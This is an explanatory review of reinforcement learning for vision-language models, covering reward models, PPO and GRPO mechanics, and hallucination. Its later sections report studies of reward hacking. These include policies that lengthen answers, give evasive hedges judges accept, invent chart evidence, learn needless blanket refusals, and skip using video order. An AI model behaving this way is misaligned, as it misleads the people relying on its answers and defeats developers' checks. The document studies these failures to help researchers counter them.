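VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs should also be treated with caution, because some come from POVID and RLHF-V. A reward model trained on either dataset could recognize how that dataset's losing answers are written. The small VLMs used to filter the pairs were general-purpose judges, so they would not necessarily have removed such patterns. Li, Fan and colleagues trained on neither dataset, but they note that the benchmark's errors resemble the ones they inserted into captions, which may have helped their model reach 81%. In their experiments, a reward model with a lower benchmark score picked captions with fewer hallucinations than one with a higher score.

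### A small detector trained on a VLM's own judgments

Small reward models can be useful. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built one from CLIP, the kind of network that LLaVA uses to encode images. CLIP turns an image and a short text into vectors, and the reward is their cosine similarity, which is highest when they point in the same direction.

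The training data required no human labels. A VLM described images under four conditions, which paired a clean or noisy image with a prompt that either asked for an ordinary description or encouraged speculation. The descriptions were split into phrases, and the VLM judged whether each phrase was consistent with the clean image. CLIP was then trained to rate accepted phrases as more similar to the image than rejected ones, with each example weighted by the VLM's stated probabilities.

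The trained model correctly classified 80.5% of items in a test set from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, and 72.0% on M-HalDetect. An ordinary version of CLIP scored 75.0% and 68.9%. Gunjal and colleagues' two-category models did better on M-HalDetect, but they were much larger and had trained on its human labels.

The other published figures are hard to interpret. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report a precision of 88.9% and a recall of 88.6% for their model on AMBER. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of a test set belongs to the detected category. The figures for the three models they compare on AMBER imply shares of 45%, 78% and 87%, but a single test set can have only one such share. If 87% is right, always choosing the more common category would be more accurate than their trained model. The figures may be based on different definitions or subsets, so even the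 improvement over ordinary CLIP is uncertain.

The reward model still helped reduce hallucination. Zhang, Bai and colleagues used it to score each phrase as LLaVA-1.5-7B generated it, and had LLaVA generate a different continuation when the score was too low. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were wrong fell from 7.8% to 3.9%. The share of objects in the images that the descriptions covered fell slightly, from 51.0% to 48.2%. The method took about four times as long as M3ID, another technique that adjusts a VLM's output during generation.

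Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that hallucinations in 500 of LLaVA's captions were most common at the beginning of a phrase, where the model introduces a new object or detail. It therefore makes sense to check phrases early, because a reward given only after the whole answer can't stop the model from building on a mistake.

### Errors that reward models still miss

Reward models still judge long answers less accurately than short ones. Li, Fan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model correctly ranked 91% of the pairs of short visual answers but only 73% of the pairs of long answers in the general correctness category. This is a problem for reducing hallucination because VLMs hallucinate most in detailed descriptions.

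Reward models are probably also weak at detecting wrong counts, attributes and positions, though the evidence is limited. Of the 895 errors that Li, Wei and colleagues labeled in VL-RewardBench, 59% concern whether an object is present. Only 60 concern counts and 69 concern attributes such as color, so an error rate for either type has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Positions have no category of their own, so a mistake about the position of a cat's paws or a yellow boat would count as a recognition error, along with misread signs and unfamiliar faces.

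Accuracy could therefore differ widely between types of hallucination, even for the model with the best overall hallucination score, 81%. If the labeled errors are representative, about 305 of the 749 hallucination pairs concern something other than an object's presence. The model got about 142 pairs wrong, so at one extreme it could have caught every invented object and missed nearly half of the other errors.

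## How does PPO train a vision-language model, and what keeps it stable?

PPO uses the reward model's scores to change the policy in many small steps. In each step, the policy generates a batch of new answers. PPO then makes a token more probable if the answer turned out better than expected from that point on, and less probable if it turned out worse. The answers have to be new because the policy's mistakes change during training.

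### One PPO step

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in the batch, and the software records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. In LLaVA-RLHF, fixed rules also add or deduct points for correctness and length.
3. PPO subtracts a KL penalty at each token, equal to β × log(policy's probability for the token / starting model's probability).
4. Another network, the value model, reads the image, the prompt and the answer so far, and predicts how much reward is still to come. PPO compares these predictions with the actual reward to give each token an advantage, which is positive if the answer turned out better than predicted.
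5. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, within limits.

The per-token penalties add up to the penalty on the whole answer, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the policy is 10% more likely than the starting model to choose each token of a 100-token answer, it is about 13,800 times as likely to write that answer, and with β = 0.1 the penalties total about 0.95 points.

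PPO usually calculates advantages with a method called generalized advantage estimation:

δ_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γλA_(t+1)

Here r_t is the reward at token t, which is only the KL penalty until the last token, where the answer's score is added. V_t is the value model's prediction of future rewards before token t, so δ_t measures how much that token changed the expected total reward. γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets how much credit or blame earlier tokens get for a change. The value model is trained at the same time to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

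### The clipped update

PPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. For each token, it maximizes:

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy wrote the answer, and an earlier update in the same step raised it to 0.26. The ratio is then 1.3, and with an advantage of 2, the unclipped value is 2.6. A clip range ε of 0.2 caps the ratio at 1.2, which gives a clipped value of 2.4. PPO uses the smaller value, 2.4. Making the token more probable would not increase this value, so the term contributes no gradient to the policy update.

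The next table adds the other combinations of a high or low ratio with a positive or negative advantage:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | PPO uses | Remaining push on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Down |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Up |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability only when that probability has already moved far enough in the right direction. If it has moved the wrong way, PPO can still correct it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, explains that maximizing the unclipped value alone would lead to excessively large updates. Clipping doesn't fully prevent these, since updates for other tokens can still move a probability beyond the range. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization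 for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate a real limit on update size with little computation.

Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the policy hasn't changed yet and every ratio is 1. It matters only if developers make several updates with the same sampled answers.

### How one wrong detail affects the whole answer

Sun and colleagues set both γ and λ to 1, so a token's advantage is the total reward that follows it minus the value model's prediction before the token. Since the reward model gives one score at the end of a response, accurate and hallucinated tokens share the same final reward.

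Take the answer that correctly describes a black couch and then wrongly places the cat's paws "tucked under its chest". Suppose the value model predicts a final score of 1.5 until the word "tucked", lowers its prediction to 1.0 right after it, and turns out to be right. Ignoring the KL penalty, and counting each word as one token, "tucked" comes six tokens after "black". The advantages depend on λ:

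| λ | "black" (accurate) | "tucked" (hallucinated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

With LLaVA-RLHF's setting, training on this answer lowers the probability of "black" as much as that of "tucked", even though the value model's estimate dropped exactly where the answer went wrong. The policy can still learn the difference over many answers. An accurate color will appear in both good and bad answers, so its advantages roughly cancel out, while false claims appear mostly in answers with lower scores. But this takes more samples than penalizing the right words from the start.

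A lower λ confines the penalty to the mistake, but only if the value model reliably detects errors in unfinished answers. LLaVA-RLHF's value model started as a copy of the reward model, which had only learned to score finished answers. Setting λ to 1 reduces the harm from a poor value model.

### LLaVA-RLHF's settings

Sun and colleagues took their version of PPO from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing ways to train text chatbots on feedback. The table lists their main settings:

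| Setting | Value | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | About 72,000, used four times each | Learning from too narrow a set of images and questions |
| Answers per step | 512, for about 500 steps | Updates that depend on a few unusual answers |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00003, then gradually lower | Changes that are too large, especially late in training |
| Maximum gradient norm | 1 | One extreme batch causing a very large update |
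| KL coefficient (β) | 0.1, held constant | Drifting toward answers that the reward model can't judge |
| Normalization of advantages | Over all 512 answers | Unreliable averages from small groups |
| Starting point of the value model | The reward model | Poor advantage estimates early in training |

Four passes over 72,000 prompts produce 288,000 answers, enough for 562 batches of 512, so "about 500" steps is a loose rounding. Sun and colleagues do not report the clip range. They used 256 answers per update, so each 512-answer step had at least two updates and clipping could take effect.

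The gradient is the list of changes that would improve the objective fastest, and its norm is its length. If the norm is 5, the software divides every entry by 5, which shrinks the update without changing its direction.

Normalizing the advantages means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Other software did this separately for each minibatch, the small group of answers that a GPU processes at once. *AlpacaFarm* found that this made training unstable when minibatches were small, and normalized over the whole batch instead. The problem could be worse in LLaVA-RLHF, where the length penalty for a detailed description is four times the penalty for an equally long answer to a general question. In a minibatch with both kinds, the difference in length penalties could easily outweigh the difference between accurate and inaccurate answers. Normalizing over 512 answers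 makes the scale more consistent, but doesn't remove the difference between the two kinds of question, which the value model has to learn to predict.

*AlpacaFarm* also found that starting the value model from the reward model worked "much better" than starting it from the fine-tuned model. Success was measured by the reward model's score, so this shows that PPO became better at raising that score but doesn't show that the answers improved. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), three earlier PPO systems for text did not start the value model from the reward model.

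The KL coefficient is harder to compare between projects because, as *AlpacaFarm* cautions, the right value depends on the scale of the rewards and on when training stops. *AlpacaFarm* used 0.02 with human preferences, while Sun and colleagues used 0.1 for LLaVA-RLHF. LLaVA-RLHF's rules can deduct up to 40 points, so its larger coefficient may still restrain the policy less than 0.02 restrained a chatbot with a smaller range of rewards.

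Other evidence on batch size also comes from text-only models. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), PPO with eight answers per question raised a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.5% to 59.1% with 1,024 questions per batch and to 60.1% with 4,096. For a fixed total number of answers, sampling four or eight per question worked better than sampling one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that larger prompt batches sped up training but lowered performance somewhat. The researchers recovered most of the loss by sampling more answers per prompt and using more of them in each update.

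Sun and colleagues report no runs that change these PPO settings one at a time. LLaVA-RLHF shows that together they can train a VLM, but the evidence for particular settings comes from text models.

They use only the first question in each LLaVA conversation, which avoids GPT-4's errors in earlier turns and also helps the reward model. If an earlier turn contained a false statement, the policy would have to build on it or contradict it, and a weak reward model might score the wrong choice higher. However, the policy is not trained on follow-up questions during reinforcement learning.

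### Fitting four models on one GPU

PPO needs the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model at the same time. In the smaller version of LLaVA-RLHF, the policy and the starting model have 7 billion parameters each. The reward model has 13 billion, and so does the value model, because it starts as a copy of the reward model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of all four take up 80 gigabytes, the entire memory of a large GPU from 2023.

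Training takes even more memory because the software also stores a gradient and several running averages for each parameter it adjusts. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per trained parameter, so fully training the policy and value models would take 320 gigabytes, plus 40 for the two models that don't change.

Sun and colleagues used LoRA here too, which let them fit everything on one GPU. With a rank of 64, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is the product of a 4,096 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 4,096 matrix. Together, these have about 524,000 numbers, 3% of the 16.8 million in the original.

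LoRA also lets models share their frozen weights. The starting model is the policy with its LoRA matrices switched off, and the reward and value models can use the same 13 billion weights with different added matrices. This would reduce the frozen weights from 80 gigabytes to 40. In the larger version of LLaVA-RLHF, all four models are built on the same 13-billion-parameter model, so they could all share a single 26-gigabyte copy. Sun and colleagues do not say whether they shared weights, but the smaller version would hardly fit on one GPU without sharing, since training also needs memory for images, text and intermediate results.

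### PPO in a later VLM

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* used its 7-billion-parameter reward model to train the VLM IXC-2.5-Chat with PPO. As in LLaVA-RLHF, the value model started from the reward model. The other settings differ: batches of 256, a learning rate of 0.00005, a clip range of 0.2, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

With these values of γ and λ, a token 10 places before a mistake receives 54% of the blame for it, and a token 50 places before receives 5%. Accurate statements early in a long answer are therefore better protected from blame for later mistakes than in LLaVA-RLHF. But γ also discounts the final score. The trained model's answers to one set of user requests averaged 274 tokens. If the score arrives only at the end of an answer that long, it is discounted to about 6% of its value at the first token, so it provides only a weak training signal for improving the opening words.

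The training improved the model's conversation without much damage elsewhere. Its score rose from 37.5 to 74.6 on WildVision, a test based on user requests, and from 45.8 to 54.8 on MM-Vet v2. Its scores on knowledge tests changed little (79.4 to 79.0 on MMBench, for example), and the largest reported loss was 1.7 points, on questions about charts. The researchers did not test hallucination separately or report how results vary between runs, so this is evidence that PPO can train a VLM successfully but not that it does so reliably.

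The published formula for the update probably contains a mistake. It divides the policy's probability for a token by the starting model's, whereas PPO divides by the probability the policy gave that token when it was sampled. If the formula were used as written, a good token would no longer be reinforced once it was 20% more probable than in the starting model, no matter how long training lasted. That limit would be hard to reconcile with the large change in WildVision scores.

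### GRPO and RLOO: comparing answers with each other

Many developers now use algorithms without a value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected result:

advantage = (score − group's average) / group's standard deviation

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer's score with the average of the other answers' scores and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows both for a group of four answers:

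| Score | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −0.80 |
| 0.6 | −0.45 | −0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 1.4 | 1.34 | 0.80 |

If the scores were 0.77, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.83 instead, the GRPO advantages would be the same, while RLOO's would shrink to between −0.04 and 0.04. GRPO therefore amplifies small differences within a group. This is useful if the differences are real, but a reward model's scores for nearly equal answers may differ only by chance.

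Neither algorithm solves the black couch problem, because both give every token in an answer the same advantage. Training therefore raises or lowers the probability of an accurate color and a false pose together.

VLM developers give mostly practical reasons for choosing GRPO. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) chose it to reduce memory use "by roughly half", which is plausible if the value model would be as large as the policy and both would be fully trained. LLaVA-RLHF would have saved much less memory, because a value model trained with LoRA can share the reward model's weights. *Vision-G1* (2025) used GRPO because it works well when a program can check answers automatically, in which case the developer needs neither a reward model nor a value model. However, GRPO samples several answers to every prompt, which takes time.

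*VisionThink* (2025) also describes more stable training as a general property of GRPO, but doesn't measure it on a VLM. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* keeps the KL penalty because a model might otherwise forget how to understand images or write coherently, but it doesn't test this explanation. *Vision-G1* follows earlier projects in freezing the vision encoder, which means reinforcement learning can't recover details that the encoder misses.

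### Training failures measured in VLMs

In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained the policies to describe images, using 5,000 photographs labeled for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object. Their main measure combines the share of mentioned objects that are present with the share of present objects that are mentioned. The trained policies made fewer false claims mainly because they made fewer claims overall, so their score on AMBER fell from 76.5 before training to 69.9 with GRPO, 68.3 with Dr. GRPO and 61.1 with DAPO.

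Long and colleagues attribute this partly to the shared advantage, and their method, SCAPO, gives each part of a sentence its own reward. In the settings they used, the reward is 1 if the part mentions a new object that is present and none that is absent, -1 if it mentions any absent object, and -0.1 if it mentions no object on the list. Each token's advantage is the reward for its part of the sentence, with no value model and no comparison within a group. In "a plate of broccoli, with a fork beside it", the part about broccoli would still get a reward of 1 if the fork was invented. SCAPO raised the AMBER score to 82.8.

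They also tried other ways of assigning rewards:

- A penalty for the whole answer's hallucination rate reduced that rate to 4%, but the descriptions covered far fewer of the objects present.
- A reward for the whole answer's combined score increased coverage, but the hallucination rate rose to 17%.
- Separate rewards for single objects gave unstable results, with both coverage and hallucination increasing.

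So rewards for the whole answer failed in two different ways, which supports using more local rewards. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because SCAPO's reward also uses a different formula, which penalizes saying nothing that can be checked. The comparison also leaves out PPO, whose value model might have separated the good parts of an answer from the bad ones. And SCAPO would not catch the mistake about the cat's paws, because its labels record only whether objects are present.

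Clipping cannot explain the difference between the methods. Long and colleagues set the clip range to 0.2 but made only one update with each batch, so the ratios were always 1, apart from small numerical errors. The policies that included less in their answers changed gradually over 312 steps, and limiting the size of each update does not prevent many small updates in the wrong direction.

### Warnings from text models

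Studies of text models describe more sudden failures. If every answer in a group gets the same score, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) made such groups 58–63% less frequent by adding artificial scores to them, which improved results on mathematics problems. Tied scores matter most when a reward can take only a few values, like the 2 or 0 points LLaVA-RLHF gives for multiple-choice answers. A reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score.

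*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that length penalties often lead to a different collapse under GRPO, a sudden drop in both the length and the accuracy of a model's answers. One possible cause is the division by the standard deviation in GRPO's formula. If four answers are all correct, only their length penalties differ, and dividing by a small standard deviation turns a trivial difference in length into a strong push toward the shortest answer. A developer who combined LLaVA-RLHF's length rule with GRPO could run into this problem.

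Long training can also make a model's answers too uniform, a problem called entropy collapse. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) counters this with a KL penalty on the model's distance from a fixed reference model, which it periodically replaces. LLaVA-RLHF kept its starting model as the reference throughout, but its training was short.

Research on text-only models also contradicts the claim that removing the value model makes training more stable. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), GRPO often collapses abruptly when it trains models to use search tools over several turns, while PPO tends to remain more stable in comparable settings. Describing a photograph in one turn is a simpler task for a VLM, so this result may not apply there. To find out, researchers would have to train the same VLM several times with each method, using the same reward model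 and number of sampled answers.

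## How do policies gain reward without becoming more accurate?

A VLM's training can be stable, with steadily rising reward, without making the model more accurate. In early experiments by Sun and colleagues, the plain reward model missed some hallucinations, and PPO raised the reward by making answers longer instead of more truthful. The policy improved on LLaVA-Bench, a general test of helpfulness, but not on their hallucination benchmark.

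Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains reward without the improvement that developers wanted the reward to measure. This doesn't require intent, because PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable regardless of why they scored well.

A policy can gain reward by writing longer answers, even when some of the added sentences are false. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for each extra sentence, because annotators tended to prefer informative answers, and deducts 0.3 points when it detects that a sentence is false. If one extra sentence in five is false and the reward model detects half of the false ones, each extra sentence adds 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.17 points on average. Ten more sentences then raise the score by 1.7 points and add two hallucinations. Perfect detection would only reduce the gain per sentence to 0.14 points, so removing the incentive to add such sentences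 also requires a much larger deduction for false ones.

### Why optimization finds a reward model's errors

A reward model's score reflects an answer's real quality plus some error. Training toward high scores therefore favors both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyze the simplest case, in which the errors are random and unrelated to quality. If quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. Quality still rises with the score in this case, but on average only half as fast.

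Quality can fall when training produces answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any in those pairs.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues used text-only models and a large reward model in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels, and PPO trained a policy on the smaller models' scores. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. This formula fitted the gold score well:

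gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The starting model's score is 0. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7 and returns to 0 when d is 7.4. Beyond that point, the trained policy is worse than the starting model.

The experiment leaves out annotator error, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. A policy trained on human preferences can exploit the annotators' mistakes as well as the reward model's.

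Wang and colleagues emphasize that a reward compresses many qualities into one number, so very different answers can receive the same score. If one description puts the cat's paws in the right place and another puts them in the wrong place, but both score 1.2, the reward doesn't train the policy to prefer the accurate one.

### Long answers, evasive answers and invented evidence

A policy can gain reward by making its text longer or shorter. *CapRL* (2025) and its successor, *CapRL++* (2026), report that policies trained to write captions exploit a judge's preference for long or short text. *CCCaption* (2026) lists overly verbose descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has caused in captioning. Long and colleagues' policies, by contrast, reduced their false claims mainly by saying less overall.

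A policy can gain reward by giving evasive answers that a judge accepts. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes pilot experiments in which a policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about speed in a relativity problem with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judges gave these answers high rewards. The behavior appeared only after more than 500 training iterations, so a short pilot run could have missed it.

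Honest uncertainty can turn into hedging. In its answer about a parked motorcycle with no rider, LLaVA-RLHF adds that the rider could be a man, a woman or someone non-binary, and warns against making assumptions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well even on their own hallucination benchmark.

A policy can also invent evidence for a correct answer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a policy that answered a question about a chart correctly but made up the visual details it cited. A reward that checks only the final answer gives this response full credit.

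Some policies gain reward with little help from the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs without any visual information and then tested them with images. A 3-billion-parameter model improved about half as much as it did when trained with images, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved almost four fifths as much. The models may have learned useful skills, such as reasoning better about what they could already see. But a higher benchmark score after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a model sees better.

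Ye and colleagues also found a task that did improve visual skill. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to find a target in crowded scenes raised its success rate from 42.5% to 87.5% on scenes more crowded than any in its training data. Training on blank gray images produced essentially none of this gain. Adding a caption that answered the training question reduced the gain by nearly two thirds, presumably because the model no longer needed the image to answer. This supports Sun and colleagues' decision to show captions to the reward model but not to the policy.

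### Testing three rewards on models of four sizes

Yao and colleagues studied reward hacking in Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. After supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trained each model with one of three automated rewards:

- **The outcome-only reward** checks whether the model refused. For a dangerous question, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. For a harmless question, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5.
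- **The answer-aware reward** gives less weight to refusing or answering and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer.
- **The evidence-aware reward** also gives points for words on a list of things visible in the image, and deducts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference.

The outcome-only reward encourages unnecessary refusals because the policy isn't given the labels that mark questions as dangerous. If the chance that a question is dangerous is p, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) points on average, and answering loses the same amount. Refusing is better whenever p is above one third. In the main training set, 36% of the questions were dangerous, so a policy that couldn't distinguish them from the rest would earn the most by refusing every question. All three rewards also deduct 0.01 points per word, which further favors short refusals.

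Another VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the trained models' answers to 320 new questions. It marked an answer as hacking if, for example, it was generic, ignored the question or refused without good reason. The judge also scored the answers from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the results for questions that were clearly harmless or clearly dangerous:

| Model size | Hacking, outcome-only | Hacking, answer-aware | Hacking, evidence-aware | Answers worse than before, answer-aware |
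|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but the 32-billion-parameter model still got worse with the outcome-only reward. 54.9% of its answers were worse than before, and its average score fell by 0.64 points. With the answer-aware reward, average scores rose slightly at every size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points. Many individual answers still got worse, although some of this may be noise, since two equally good models would also beat each other on some questions.

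Adding ambiguous questions, which were neither clearly harmless nor clearly dangerous, increased hacking. For the smallest model, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% with the answer-aware one. The outcome-only reward gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it, so it directly rewards the behavior that the judge marks as hacking.

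### Did training create the failures?

A high hacking rate alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the hacking, because the starting model may have behaved the same way. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among only the answers that earned more reward than the starting model's answer to the same question.

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacked. If 50 answers earned more reward than before and 25 of those are hacked, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, compared with 40% overall, so failures are more common among the answers whose reward increased. Yao and colleagues found this pattern with the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, in both the smallest and the largest model.

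They conclude that training creates failures. The new measure alone doesn't prove this, because the starting model might also have failed on the same question but received a lower reward. The fall in average scores under the outcome-only reward is stronger evidence of harm.

### When checking for visual evidence makes things worse

The evidence-aware reward led to more hacking than the answer-aware one at every model size. Matching an answer against a list of words doesn't test what the answer says about the objects it names. If the list includes "white cat" and "black couch", an answer that describes a black cat on a white couch uses the same words and can earn the same bonus.

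The increases were 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, or about 7 to 11 answers out of 320, so any one could be due to chance, but their consistent direction makes a real effect more plausible. At the least, the extra visual information did not help.

In a separate experiment on charts, Yao and colleagues used a VLM to check whether an answer's claims matched the image. Adding this check to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the different result to the more reliable check, but the task changed too. They also used the same VLM to evaluate hacking, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

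The chart experiments also included a reward for format alone. It increased 4.7-fold during training, while accuracy increased only 1.1-fold.

### GRPO, RLOO and an extreme reward

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using a reward that was very easy to hack. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points, whatever the question. Other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, and everything else lost 1, with further deductions for length.

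GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53%, depending on model size, while RLOO's was 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with 2 billion parameters to 45.5% with 8 billion.

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO weakens extreme rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer in a group of eight uses the rewarded sentence and scores 5, while the others score −1. Its advantage is about 2.6 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO, so RLOO pushes the policy toward the sentence more strongly. But GRPO also learned this reward the most slowly of the three methods, so some of its apparent resistance may be because all the runs stopped before it had exploited the reward as fully as the others did. Longer training could narrow the gap.

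These results apply to human-preference training only by analogy. The rewards were automated, the judge was a model, and most of what it counted as hacking was unhelpful refusal rather than hallucination. A reward model trained on human preferences makes different errors, and annotators would probably not favor one stock refusal for every photograph. The study also used only one family of VLMs. With either kind of reward, though, training can make the policy worse when the reward favors something easier to produce than a good answer.

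### When a video model stops using the order of events

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked one such shortcut throughout training. He used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions about videos, with a reward for correct answers and a small bonus for the right format. At regular intervals, he tested the model on unfamiliar videos, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. If the model gave the same answer both times, it had apparently not used the order of events.

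About 75–78% of answers stayed the same early in training. The share rose sharply between roughly steps 16 and 24 and soon reached about 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

Xu then added a penalty λ for each correct answer that didn't change when the frames were shuffled:

| Penalty (λ) | Same answer after shuffling | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
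| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and that the penalty removed the inflated part. But the penalty may instead have lowered accuracy by rewarding mistakes on questions that don't depend on the order of events, such as what color a car is. With λ = 1, a correct answer that stays the same earns 0 points, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. Many of the test questions may not have depended on order, since 78% of answers were both correct and unchanged without the penalty. A model that ignores the order of the frames may still be using the details in each frame.

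The timing results are still useful. Xu applied the penalty for 50 steps to copies of the model from different points in training. When the penalty started before the sharp rise, the share of unchanged answers fell to 60%. When it started after the shortcut was established, the share stayed between 78% and 88%. In a longer run with the penalty from the start, the model first learned the shortcut and later partly unlearned it, so late correction may be slow rather than impossible. Xu presents this as a case study of one model and one kind of penalty.

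### How good are the defenses?

**The KL penalty** has the most evidence, nearly all from text-only models, and the results are mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, because it kept the policy closer to the starting model but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from it. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty worked reasonably well, but that discouraging large gradients usually worked better, especially with a weak reward model.

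A stronger KL penalty can also prevent useful learning. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the policy close to a starting model that was worse than what training could achieve. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects more fundamentally that the penalty narrows the search but leaves the faulty reward unchanged. Consistent with this, LLaVA-RLHF's answers grew longer despite the penalty.

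Fresh labels address the faulty reward directly, because annotators judge the answers the policy has learned to give to exploit it. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, two rounds would raise the score at d = 2.7 from 1.4 to 2.3. They did not test this prediction, and it assumes each new reward model is as good as the first.

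New labels also don't remove errors that annotators keep making. Sun and colleagues decided against collecting new labels, though a second set of 10,000 would have cost at most about $5,000 at their prices. Without a test, it isn't clear whether a second set would have been worth the money.

Gao and colleagues found that **larger reward models** were harder to exploit, with β falling steadily as size increased. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak gold score from 1.4 to 1.8. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. LLaVA-RLHF used 10,000 comparisons, well above this threshold, but its human labels are noisier than the gold model's. Size alone was not enough in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where a plain 13-billion-parameter reward model did not improve the smaller policy's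 hallucination score.

**Added facts** have the most direct support in VLMs as a way to reduce reward hacking. In Yao and colleagues' study, giving the reward access to a reference answer lowered hacking by 5 to 17 percentage points at every model size. However, the answer-aware reward also changed the points for refusing, so the reference answer doesn't explain the whole drop. How a reward uses the facts matters as much as having them, as the word lists show. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model processes captions as sentences, so it could in principle detect swapped colors, which a word list can't.

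Length penalties stop a policy from gaining reward simply by writing longer answers, the most obvious exploit, but they can push it toward saying too little. They may also fail to prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in text-only methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The correction did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

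More detailed rewards could make exploitation harder by identifying which words are wrong. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) introduced PERCEVAL, which does this for a VLM's reasoning. During training, measured hallucinations fell and then leveled off. The researchers infer that the policy wasn't exploiting the reward model, because measured hallucinations would then have kept falling. But they could also level off if the policy learned to avoid the errors PERCEVAL detects and kept making others.

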